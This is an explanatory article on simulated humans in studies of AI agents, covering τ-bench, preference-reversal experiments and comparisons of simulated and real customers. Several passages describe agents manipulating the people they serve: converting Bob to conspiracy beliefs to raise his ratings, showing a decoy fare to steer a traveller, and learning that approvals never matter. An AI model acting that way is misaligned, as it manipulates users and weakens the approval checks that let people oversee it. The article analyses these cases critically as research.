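# Simulated Humans as Stand-ins for Human Preferences in Studies of AI Agents and Oversight

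## What is a simulated human, and what does it stand in for?

A simulated human is a program that takes a person's place in a study. Researchers who build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, such as booking a flight or changing an order) need someone to give the agent a task, answer its questions and react to what it does. Researchers who train AI systems on human preferences need someone to choose the better of two results. Recruiting people for either job is slow and expensive, so researchers often use simulated humans instead. A simulated human may draw on a short list of prepared answers, or it may be a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) with a written character to play.

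Simulated humans are named for the job they do. A simulated user gives an agent a task and talks with the agent. A simulated teacher supplies preference labels, a simulated partner works alongside an agent on a shared task, and a simulated overseer approves or rejects an AI system's work. Fidelity is how closely any of these resembles real people.

### How researchers build them

The least flexible kind of simulated human is a scripted human, whose goals and permitted responses the researcher sets before the interaction starts. With an agent that books trips, for example, the researcher might write "budget 500 dollars, aisle seat, approve when asked", and the program would answer the agent using only that line.

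Early research on spoken dialogue systems used deterministic simulated users. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) points out that these cannot reproduce the variability of real behaviour. The first statistical models, by contrast, were too erratic. A 1997 model chose each reply based only on the system's last question, so its users continuously changed their goal and the conversations dragged on. In the survey's example, a passenger is flying from New York and, one turn later, wants to go to New York. Later designers solved this by keeping the goal fixed for the whole dialogue. This was sensible, but it also removed reasonable changes of mind.

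Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, divide the simulated user's state into a goal and an agenda, which acts as a simple memory. The goal contains constraints (a bar, serving beer, in the centre of town) and requests (its name, address and phone number). The agenda is a stack of things still to say, with a goodbye at the bottom. At each turn the simulator takes a small random number of items off the top, and each reply from the system adds new ones. In the paper's example, the system mishears, offers a wine bar and asks about price. The simulator puts a correction on top of the stack and the price answer beneath it, so the simulated user first insists on beer and mentions "cheap" a turn later. Hand-set probabilities govern these steps. The simulated user can also relax a constraint, for instance to "any drink" when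 the system reports that nothing matches.

A typical training run for their dialogue system took 60,000 simulated conversations. When 40 people then tried a system trained this way, it recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues. This is good evidence that training with a crude simulator can carry over to people. But the people also worked from assigned tasks that all had solutions, so the test covered only users who already had a goal.

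An agenda can be built without a large collection of annotated dialogues, but an expert has to write its rules. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) describes that work as laborious and error-prone, and as impractical for complicated tasks such as negotiation. The stack has recently reappeared in simulators built on language models. In *ARGUS* (2026), a model first reads the current stack and outputs changes to it, then writes the user's reply in a second step.

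When a study needs choices but no conversation, the simulated human can be a formula. The researcher writes a reward function, a rule that scores every outcome, and the program picks the option with the higher score, often with some randomness added. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers this way and gave them a range of irrationalities, because they thought perfect answers were unrealistic and real human input was prohibitive for quick tests of algorithms.

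Simulated humans can also be built from recorded play. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded pairs of people playing a cooperative cooking game in which two players put onions in pots and deliver soup. They collected about 16 games on each kitchen layout and used behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict a person's next move from the current state of the kitchen. They split the recordings to train two such models for each layout. The agent practised with one and was tested with the other, the "proxy human", so that it could not score well merely by learning its practice partner's quirks. Some of the clones got stuck repeating a useless action, such as walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that forced a random move.

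Today a simulated user is usually an existing chatbot model that a researcher has prompted to play a part. The prompt in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) is representative. The model must stay in character, never refer to being an AI, keep its replies short and natural, and output a stop marker once it has reached its goal. A description of the user follows. The guidelines in *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) are stricter. The model must follow its scenario, treat anything the scenario omits as unknown, and hold details back until the agent asks for them. It may not invent details because an invented order number, for example, would ruin the test. But this also means the model answers "I don't know" to a question the scenario's author did not foresee, while a person might start to think about it.

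Researchers also mix these constructions. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, the customer's opening request comes word for word from a script, and a language model writes all of the customer's later turns.

The most flexible simulated users come from fine-tuning, which means training a language model further on what real users wrote. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) started from 384,336 conversations between people and ChatGPT, and trained a model to produce the user's next message rather than the assistant's. They added a special marker for the point at which the user leaves. They also gave the model a statement of the user's intent. Without one, they could not steer the simulator towards a task, but when the statement was complete, the simulator copied its text, so they settled on a high-level summary.

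A second language model wrote each of those summaries after reading the whole conversation. If a person worked out what they wanted halfway through, the summary may well present it as what they wanted from the start.

How the simulator is built changes the results. In the same work, GPT-4o's success rate as an assistant in coding and maths conversations fell from 74.6% with a prompted simulator to 57.4% with the fine-tuned one. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic, though the drop alone does not show that it is.

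Simulated humans range from scripts to fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models have much more freedom in how they speak or move, but every type is still given its goal from outside, as a line of script, a reward function, a scenario or a summary of intent.

### Producing the interaction and judging it

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates two roles a simulated human can play: generating the human side of an interaction and evaluating the result. A simulated partner in the cooking game plays only the first role, since it moves about the kitchen while the game calculates the score. Simulated teachers and overseers evaluate the result.

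One model can both write the user's messages and judge the assistant's answers. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulator writes a hidden evaluation before each user message, recording whether the assistant followed the instruction, a rating and a short comment. In one example, a user pastes in an error message, and the hidden evaluation gives the assistant's previous answer a 1 for invalid formatting. Combining the two roles lets the verdict take account of the whole conversation. But if the model is wrong about what people want, the error distorts both the conversation and the verdict, and nothing inside the study would reveal it.

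A simulated human that matches real people in one role may not match them in the other, so Zhou and colleagues report the roles separately. They found differences from real people in both.

### Why researchers use them

The most obvious reason to simulate people is that collecting conversations from them takes a lot of their time. For *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people, who each spent two to three hours on average. They then generated 1,856 comparable conversations with a language model in the user's place. Training a dialogue system requires far more conversations. Schatzmann and colleagues noted in their 2006 survey that annotated dialogue collections held about a thousand conversations, while even a trivial dialogue problem had more than 100,000 combinations of situation and action to explore.

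Experiments with people are hard to repeat. In *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, Balog and Zhai (2023) observe that people learn from doing a task, so someone who has tested one system is no longer the same test subject for a second. A simulated user starts afresh every time, and a researcher can change one trait, such as patience, while keeping the rest fixed. Balog and Zhai suggest that simulation may be the only way to run reproducible experiments on interactive systems. They may be right, but a simulator can give the same wrong result every time, and they accept that somebody must still check it against real data.

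Simulated humans are also useful for studies that researchers should not run on real people, or should not run on them yet. Balog and Zhai mention searches of medical records and private email, where simulation keeps the experimenter from seeing confidential material. They also mention untested designs that could put off the users of a live product. The same reasoning applies to an agent that might spend a customer's money or give a patient bad advice, because nobody is harmed if it makes its first mistakes on a simulated person.

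### How τ-bench works

Much of the evidence about simulated users comes from one benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). It was designed to test customer-service agents and has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The name is short for "tool-agent-user". *Lost in Simulation* (2026) chose it as a testbed because it is so widely used.

1. An annotator writes an instruction for the customer, which the agent never sees. In one shop task the customer is Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief.
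2. The agent receives a policy document and a set of tools. The tools are functions that read or change the shop's database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The policy sets rules, for example that the shop exchanges only orders it has already delivered. The tools enforce some of the rules, and the agent has to observe the others unaided.
3. A language model, originally a version of GPT-4, plays the customer. Its input is the instruction and the conversation so far, without the agent's tool calls. Its wording varies from run to run, and it ends the conversation with a stop marker.
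4. A program compares the final database with the one that the annotator specified, and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer asked for. Mei Davis's task succeeds only if the agent made exactly one change, the return of the water bottle with the refund to her credit card, and mentioned both 54.04 and 41.64.

The score is the product of the two checks, r = r_action × r_output. Each factor is 0 or 1, so there is no partial credit.

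Yao and colleagues also measured whether an agent succeeds every time. They defined pass^k as the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. With 6 successes in 8 attempts, the ordinary success rate is 75%, but pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. The best agent they tested, built on GPT-4o, solved 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Measuring pass^8 with real people would require customers who could make the same request eight times without remembering the previous attempt.

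The database check works only if each task has a single correct ending. If an instruction left out the payment method, the simulated customer might name one card in one run and another in the next, and two equally good conversations would leave different databases. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each draft instruction, read the conversation and reworded the instruction, repeating this until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. This gave them an objective score without human judges. It also removed any indecision in the customer that could have led to a second acceptable ending.

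Yao and colleagues acknowledge other limits. An agent can pass without asking for the confirmation that the policy requires. In one task, the simulated customer accepts a lamp on the agent's recommendation without checking its features. The researchers reply that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that coping with them is the agent's job. This is a fair answer if the customer is merely careless, but it does not address a customer who has no settled idea of what the lamp should be like.

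Later benchmarks keep the basic arrangement. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which the customer can also use tools, as when a caller to technical support changes a setting on their own phone. *T1-Bench* (2026) pairs a simulated customer that has predefined goals with an agent that has tools. The design also lets researchers replace the simulated customer with a real person and change nothing else. Zhou and colleagues did this with 451 participants, who, like the simulated customer, played the customer described in the instruction.

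### The script and the traveller

Suppose the simulated human talking to the trip-booking agent has the script "budget 500 dollars, aisle seat, approve when asked". The agent finds a flight for 480 dollars with a free aisle seat, asks for confirmation, gets a yes and books. The final database matches the target, and the agent scores 1.

Suppose a real traveller opens with the same request. The agent asks how many bags she will bring, and she has not thought about luggage. She dislikes the first flight it offers but cannot say why. After looking at the alternatives, she raises her budget and books a flight for 560 dollars, which she is pleased with. An annotator could not have recorded that booking as the correct answer in advance, because she did not want it when the conversation began. A check against her opening request would count the booking as a failure, but would have passed an agent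 that talked her into the first flight.

Developers can run the scripted conversation thousands of times before any traveller uses the agent. If the agent succeeds with the script, what can they conclude about how it will serve a real traveller?

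## How do people form preferences, and what does a script leave out?

Before the agent asks her anything, the scripted traveller already has a budget, a seat preference and a rule for saying yes. The real traveller had to work some of this out during the conversation. Saying that she "didn't know what she wanted" could mean any of four different conditions, and an agent that mistakes one for another will respond badly.

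Ambiguity is the simplest case. The traveller knows what she wants but words it unclearly, and the agent can clear this up with one question. For example, she asks for "a morning flight", meaning one that lands before noon, and the agent looks for one that leaves before noon.

If a person's preference between two options is incomplete, asking her which she prefers cannot reveal a ranking, because she has none. Suppose she has one free week and could spend it by the sea or at her sister's. Both appeal to her, for unrelated reasons, and she ranks neither above the other. This differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent, a ten-dollar discount on one ticket would decide the matter. With an incomplete preference, the discount may bring her no closer to choosing.

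Inconsistency means her answers conflict depending on how or when the agent asks. For example, she picks a direct flight over one with a night in Lisbon, but when the agent asks what each is worth to her, she names a higher price for the one with the night in Lisbon.

Change means that her answer can differ over time or as she gets new information. If she wants an aisle seat until she hears that the route crosses the Alps at sunrise, and then wants a window, both answers are correct when she gives them.

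These conditions are hard for an observer to tell apart. If she says "aisle" in March and "window" in April, her answers fit inconsistency and a change in preference equally well, and a researcher would have to find out what happened in between to know which it was.

### Options without a ranking

Standard utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. A utility function builds in this assumption because it gives every option a number, and any two numbers can be compared. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without this assumption. Under his conditions, one can still assign numbers so that a preferred option always gets the higher one, but the option with the higher number is not always preferred. A simulated human that chose by these numbers would always pick the higher one,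 and so would report a preference even where the person has none.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments in which people showed incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation. The alternatives they list include vector-valued rewards, which keep separate scores for separate values and can leave two options unranked when each scores higher on a different value.

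### Choosing and pricing

The classic evidence of inconsistency comes from gambles, where an experimenter controls every attribute of the options. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with equal or nearly equal expected value (the average payout over many plays). In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they preferred to play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each.

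People often put the higher price on the bet they had not chosen, which would not happen if one underlying preference produced both answers. In all three experiments, the more common reversal was to choose the safe bet but put the higher price on the long shot. The percentages below are shares of all the pairs participants judged.

| Participants | Price requested | Stakes | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
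|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | lowest selling price | imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 students (of 74 who took part) | highest buying price | imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 students | lowest selling price | real winnings | 32.1% | 4.8% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. On a four-point scale, the strength of their preference for the safe bet averaged 3.10 when their prices contradicted their choice and 3.06 when their prices matched it, so they were not choosing at random between bets they liked equally.

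Carelessness could still produce conflicting answers, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which it was the only cause. Let p be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet, r the probability of an error when choosing, and s the probability of an error when pricing. The probability of choosing the safe bet and then pricing the long shot higher is p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s), and the other combinations have similar formulas. Let a and d be the observed shares of consistent answers (for the safe bet and the long shot) and b and c the shares of the two kinds of reversal. The error rates then cancel out:

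p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

The left side cannot exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. All three experiments gave a larger value. If p is one half, the two kinds of reversal should also be equally common, but in the table they clearly are not.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that pricing and choosing draw attention to different attributes of a bet. A person who sets a price starts from the amount to win, because it is already in dollars, and then adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this difference was not correlated with which bet they chose (−0.03). Possible losses strongly affected which bet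 people chose but did not affect the prices they set.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the work with casino patrons in Las Vegas, who also reversed their preferences, as students had. A travel agent that asks "which of these two?" and one that asks "what would you pay for each?" may therefore get opposite rankings from the same traveller.

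After the experiment with real winnings, the researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 participants and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more changed only after a demonstration of how the pattern could cost them money, and two refused to change anything. The transcript of one interview, which Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, includes this demonstration. The student had chosen the safe bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. The interviewer offered to sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and buy the safe bet back for 401. These trades would leave him 149 points poorer with no bet, and she could then repeat them. He saw the problem immediately and agreed that he might change something. But he refused to lower the 550, because that would not be what the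 bet was worth to him, and he said he would not be happier playing the long shot. He held both answers firmly and had no further preference that would settle which one was wrong.

### Extra options and arbitrary numbers

The set of options on offer can also shift a choice. Suppose the traveller is deciding between a cheap flight with a long stopover and a more expensive direct one, and the agent adds another direct flight at the same hour that costs even more. Nobody should want the new flight, because the first direct flight dominates it: it costs less and is just as good in every other way. The cheap flight does not dominate the new one, because it has a stopover, so the addition makes only the first direct flight look better. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that adding an option of this kind can increase the share of people who choose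 the option that dominates it.

Later research found limits to this effect. It does not typically appear when people experience the product, such as by tasting a drink, or when they see a hotel room's quality in a photograph rather than as a number. Strong prior preferences also weaken it. But flight listings consist almost entirely of numbers, so a booking agent works under conditions that favour the effect.

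Even an irrelevant number can change what people say they would pay. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported an experiment in which students first said whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Those with high digits offered considerably more. Yet the students still ranked the goods sensibly, offering more for the better of two wines. A researcher who checked only the ranking would have concluded that the students knew what the goods were worth to them. The script's "budget 500 dollars" may be arbitrary in the same way, since a traveller who had just seen a 900-dollar fare might have named a higher figure.

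### Is there a stable preference underneath?

Many psychologists conclude from such results that people construct much of what they prefer when asked. In 1991, Baruch Fischhoff contrasted the view that respondents have a value ready for any question with the view that they hold only a few basic values and must work out the rest on the spot. Bettman, Luce and Payne argued in 1998 that consumers build preferences with whatever strategy the task suggests.

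*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) examined this view with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. None of them answered every question directly. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples they had asked for, and in 75% of cases after getting an explanation. The features they needed help with varied from person to person. The study is small, and it counted any non-empty written answer as a preference, so some participants may have typed something just to fill in the form. Still, it shows that people often don't yet have a preference when they are asked for one directly.

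The economist Charles Plott proposed a rival account in the 1990s, the discovered preference hypothesis. He held that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to find out what they are. On this view, people give odd answers in the laboratory because they are new to the task, and their choices after some experience are better evidence of what they prefer. An agent could then learn far more about a traveller's preferences from their tenth conversation than from their first.

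Plott had doubted the reversals from the start. According to Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, he and David Grether repeated the gambling experiment in 1979, expecting stronger incentives and tighter controls to remove or at least shrink the effect. It persisted, and later experimenters have found it easy to reproduce and hard to eliminate.

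Loomes and Pogrebna's own results give some support to each side. They had people choose repeatedly between a bet and various sure amounts, and inferred the bet's value from those choices. When values were measured this way, the reversals largely disappeared. Most people's choices also satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, meaning that someone who usually picks A over B, and B over C, usually picks A over C. But when the same people stated a value directly, the strong pattern of reversals returned. People were therefore fairly consistent within each method, but the two methods gave conflicting preferences. These results fit Plott's belief in stable preferences better than the original experiments did, but they don't settle which set of preferences an agent should treat as the traveller's.

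People are not fully consistent even within a single kind of question. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same gambles over several weeks. One gamble carried a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning an amount between 5 and 16 cents, and each person saw each version up to 14 times. One respondent always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, his acceptance rate rose with the prize from 7% to 93%. He had a clear tendency, but a researcher could have learned little about it from a single answer near the middle of the range.

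People are most likely to have stable preferences in familiar decisions. Someone who takes the same train every Monday knows which seat she likes, and a script could stand in for her quite well. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize preference-based methods, name travel planning and grocery shopping as narrow settings in which people can usually trade time against comfort and form a complete ranking. This is a serious point against treating every traveller as undecided. It applies better to choosing between two flights on a fixed date than to deciding whether to go to the sea or to a sister's, though the same agent may have to deal with both in one conversation.

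### Writing the difference down

A scripted human answers a question q with

a = f(q; U)

where U stands for its preset goals and stays the same from the first turn to the last.

A person's answer at turn t depends on more than this:

aₜ = g(qₜ, wₜ, Oₜ, Hₜ; Uₜ)

Here w is the wording of the question, O the options she has seen and H the history of the conversation. Her goals can also develop:

Uₜ₊₁ = h(Uₜ, qₜ, wₜ, Oₜ, Hₜ)

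These formulas can express all four conditions. When a request is ambiguous, several versions of U fit what she has said. When her preference is incomplete, U doesn't rank the two options, so if she answers at all, her answer must depend on something in w, O or H. She is inconsistent when she gives conflicting answers under different wordings or option sets while U stays the same, and her preferences have changed when Uₜ₊₁ differs from Uₜ.

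When researchers add randomness to a simulated human's choices, they usually use Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U(c) is the option's utility, or its expected utility when the outcome is uncertain. The parameter β controls how reliably the simulated human picks the better option. At β = 0 it picks at random. At β = 1, it picks the better of two options that differ by one unit of utility about 73% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as β grows. The formula produces something like the variability that Mosteller and Nogee observed.

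The formula cannot capture the effect of a dominated option. If the cheap flight and the direct flight have equal utility, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Adding the overpriced direct flight, with a utility one unit lower and β = 1, reduces the original direct flight's share to 1/(1 + 1 + e⁻¹), or about 42%. A new option always adds to the denominator, so it can only lower the share of every existing option, whereas Huber and colleagues found that a dominated option can raise the share of one of them. More noise does not help, because the formula does not represent how one option changes the way another looks.

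A language model that plays the user is a less clear-cut case because it reads the whole conversation, so its replies can depend on wording, options and history even though its instructions hold U fixed. A few researchers have also built simulators whose preferences develop. Experiments are needed to find out whether either kind is swayed by the same things as a person, and by as much.

### What a "yes" is worth

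A traveller who says yes to a booking has complied with the agent's proposal, which doesn't establish that she wants the flight. She may well want it, but she may also have agreed because the agent seems to know more about fares than she does, or because she always presses "confirm". She may have just answered five other questions and want this one to be the last. Or the agent may have said that the booking will go ahead unless she objects, and objecting takes effort.

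Accepting a proposal is weaker evidence that it suits a person if she often accepts unsuitable ones too. Suppose 70% of an agent's proposals suit a traveller, and she accepts 95% of those. If she also accepts 10% of the unsuitable ones, a yes raises the probability that a proposal suits her from 70% to about 96%. If she is tired or deferential and accepts 60% of the unsuitable ones, a yes raises it only to about 79%. Her refusal is then more informative than her yes, because it lowers the probability from 70% to about 23%.

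A simulated human scripted to "approve when asked" accepts everything, so its approval is no evidence that a real person would want the proposed action. An agent that learns from such answers will learn that asking never affects whether it can go ahead.

Real approvals can be almost as uninformative about particular details. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), 300 people wrote a message, such as a reply to their mother's question about work, and then compared it with an AI agent's version. The agent's versions contained private information that the sender arguably should not share, such as an employer's confidential plans. Even so, 48.0% of participants preferred the agent's version or said that both looked good. Harmful disclosures, by the participants' own later ratings, rose from 15.7% in their drafts to 38.4% counting only those who preferred the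 agent's version, and to 55.0% including those who liked both. Many had judged the tone or wording, and in approving the message they also accepted the leak.

The later ratings also call for some caution. Participants gave them after the researchers had listed the sensitive passages one by one, and seeing a passage on such a list may make a person mind it more. The experiment shows that participants' approval differed from their considered judgement, but the way the researchers asked for that judgement partly shaped it.

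The same doubt applies to the six gamblers who changed their answers after a little persuasion. They may have noticed a mistake, or the researcher running the session may have made clear which answer she wanted, and it was easier to agree. The student in the transcript agreed that he might change something, then turned down each specific change the interviewer named.

### Which preferences should count?

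Even if a researcher knew what the traveller wanted at every moment, it would still not be obvious whether the agent had served her well. The 560-dollar flight exceeded her opening budget of 500 dollars, but the agent did a good job by her later view of the flight.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the agent's actions can change. Each state has its own reward function for judging what the agent does. They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no way of acting is best under the reward function of every state the person could reach.

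In one example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently rates exposure at −100, but once he becomes a believer, he will rate each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them loses 100 at the first step, breaks even at the second and is ahead from the third. Over three or more steps, its best policy is therefore to convert him, and he will be satisfied with the result.

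Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings to use, and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences that count | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the agent for making the person easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock the person in, or push them towards a life they come to dislike |
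| Those the person would have had at each moment without the agent | Gives up on helping the person's preferences improve, and can still reward bad influence |
| Those of each moment, provided the agent leaves their natural development alone | Often leaves the agent nothing to do |
| Those of the present moment, with no look ahead | Makes the agent less capable, and can still reward influence such as clickbait |
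| One set that the designer singles out as correct | Someone has to single it out, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
| All the sets the person could reach, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

The deliberately simple examples behind this table prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in real use. More troublingly, changing the story about Bob while keeping every number the same can make the influence look desirable. The same numbers might describe a teacher who wins over a reluctant pupil, for example. So we cannot always work out the right rule from the mathematics, even with a more accurate model of Bob.

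Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference change, which helps with part of the problem. Some preferences change because a person learns something, as when the traveller thought about luggage and then wanted a different ticket. An agent can handle these cases by aiming at what the person would want if she were better informed. Other changes, such as taking up a new way of life or adapting to an oppressive situation, leave a person with different values but no better information. In those cases, appealing to "informed preferences" does not determine which values the agent should follow.

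For general-purpose assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences as the target with the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant does not assume it knows for certain what someone wants. When the options are incomparable, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. It lets people's values change but does not manipulate them. A defender of preferences could reply that the difficulty remains, since someone must still say which influence is manipulation and which is help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They offer no definitive standard, think that society will have to settle one collectively, and agree that the assistant must still learn each user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, in ways that everyone involved finds acceptable,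 without a theory of whose wishes count.

Two conversations could both end with her choosing the 560-dollar flight. In one, the agent asks about luggage and explains what the cheaper fare leaves out. In the other, it shows her a 640-dollar flight at the same hour so that 560 looks reasonable. She may be equally pleased both times, in which case both agents would pass on a final satisfaction rating but fail a check against her opening budget. The two measures can't conflict in this way with a scripted human, because it ends with the same preferences it was given at the start.

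## Do simulated users behave like real users when an agent works for them?

Two 2026 studies replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people, who followed written instructions like the simulator's. The scoring stayed the same, so any difference in results should come mainly from who played the customer.

Zhou and colleagues used all 165 tasks. Their 451 US-based participants chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2, typed a stop command when they thought the task was over, and filled in a survey. Three groups worked through the tasks, which let the researchers measure how much one group of people differs from another. They then had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent. Four of these were specialized models, fine-tuned to imitate users or to sound human.

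*Lost in Simulation* covered fewer tasks but a wider range of people. The researchers chose 18 tasks from the online shop and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each completed four of the tasks. GPT-4o was the agent throughout, and it also played the customer in the main comparison.

### How they talk to the agent

In one shop task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, ZIP code and order number, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent could not find the account from that, and when it later asked which order it was, the participant answered "I am not sure". The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence and said it did not remember the order number. Its conversation took three turns, and its last message confirmed the item, order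 and refund method and thanked the agent.

Zhou and colleagues looked for such differences across all the conversations by counting words and patterns in the customer's messages. They grouped the counts into four dimensions. The table gives examples. UserLM-8B is one of the four specialized models.

| Dimension | What they counted | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | GPT-4o 1.0% |
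| Communication style | turns with a polite expression | 15.3% | GPT-4o 49.0% |
| Information pattern | order numbers, emails and similar identifiers per turn | 2.6 | UserLM-8B 4.8 |
| Clarification | turns expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | GPT-4o 14.6%, UserLM-8B 3.0% |
| Clarification | turns expressing certainty | 1.0% | UserLM-8B 10.6% |
| Error reaction | turns that switch to another approach | 8.4% | GPT-4o 19.1% |

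The information pattern also includes front-loading, measured as the share of a customer's words that fall in the first two turns. On a subset of 50 tasks, this share was 32% for people and 43% for a simulated customer based on GPT-5-mini.

To turn each count into a score, they compared the simulator's value M with the human value H:

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

The score is 100 when the two values are equal. GPT-4o gets about 48 for politeness and about 7 for short turns. The simulator's score for the dimension is the average of these scores. Because M and H are averages over all customers, a simulator could score 100 for politeness by making every simulated customer slightly polite, even if real customers were either very polite or curt.

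The counts for error reaction are the least reliable. The program searched every message for phrases such as "instead", without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. One participant asked to exchange a luggage set for the same one "just in red instead", which matched even though nothing had gone wrong. The example conversations are more informative. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking, and the participant replied "No, sorry, that's the wrong reservation" and later just "Wrong reservation". When GPT-4o played this customer and a booking turned out to be for a different trip, it apologized, asked for help finding the right one, and told the agent to add three bags to the booking it had found. But the researchers picked these examples to illustrate the differences, so the examples don't show how common such exchanges are.

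*Lost in Simulation*, which used a different agent and different participants, confirms that simulated customers are more polite than people. Polite expressions appeared in 39.2% of the simulated customer's turns and 19.9% of people's. The simulated customer also asked questions more often, in 18.8% of its turns compared with 9.8% for people. But the two groups' conversations had about the same number of turns, and their messages had about the same number of words on average.

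### Does the agent succeed as often?

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent passed 63.6% of the tasks when working with people. It passed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The researchers call these simulators an "easy mode" because they give information early and cooperate when the agent makes mistakes.

All four specialized models produced lower success rates than humans did. The researchers attribute this to trouble following complicated instructions, since these models also resembled people poorly in other respects.

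Two average success rates can also match by accident. Both studies therefore sort the tasks by difficulty and calculate a calibration error:

calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ |pᵢ − sᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its rate with the simulator, and wᵢ is that level's share of the tasks or completed conversations. Suppose 60% of the conversations involve easy tasks, on which the agent succeeds 70% of the time with people and 90% with the simulator. The other 40% involve hard tasks, on which it succeeds 50% of the time with people and 20% with the simulator. The agent's average success rate is 62% with both people and the simulator, but the calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 percentage points.

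In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States, and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The errors went in both directions. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with the simulated customer had been 60%.

Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, which comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They ran each task five times with the simulated customer, assigned it to one of six levels by its number of successes, and picked three tasks from each level. They then compared people's results with those same five runs. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about one time in six, and the researchers would then record a success rate of zero. If they ran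 the simulated customer again on the tasks in the bottom level, the success rate would probably rise, even though no real people took part.

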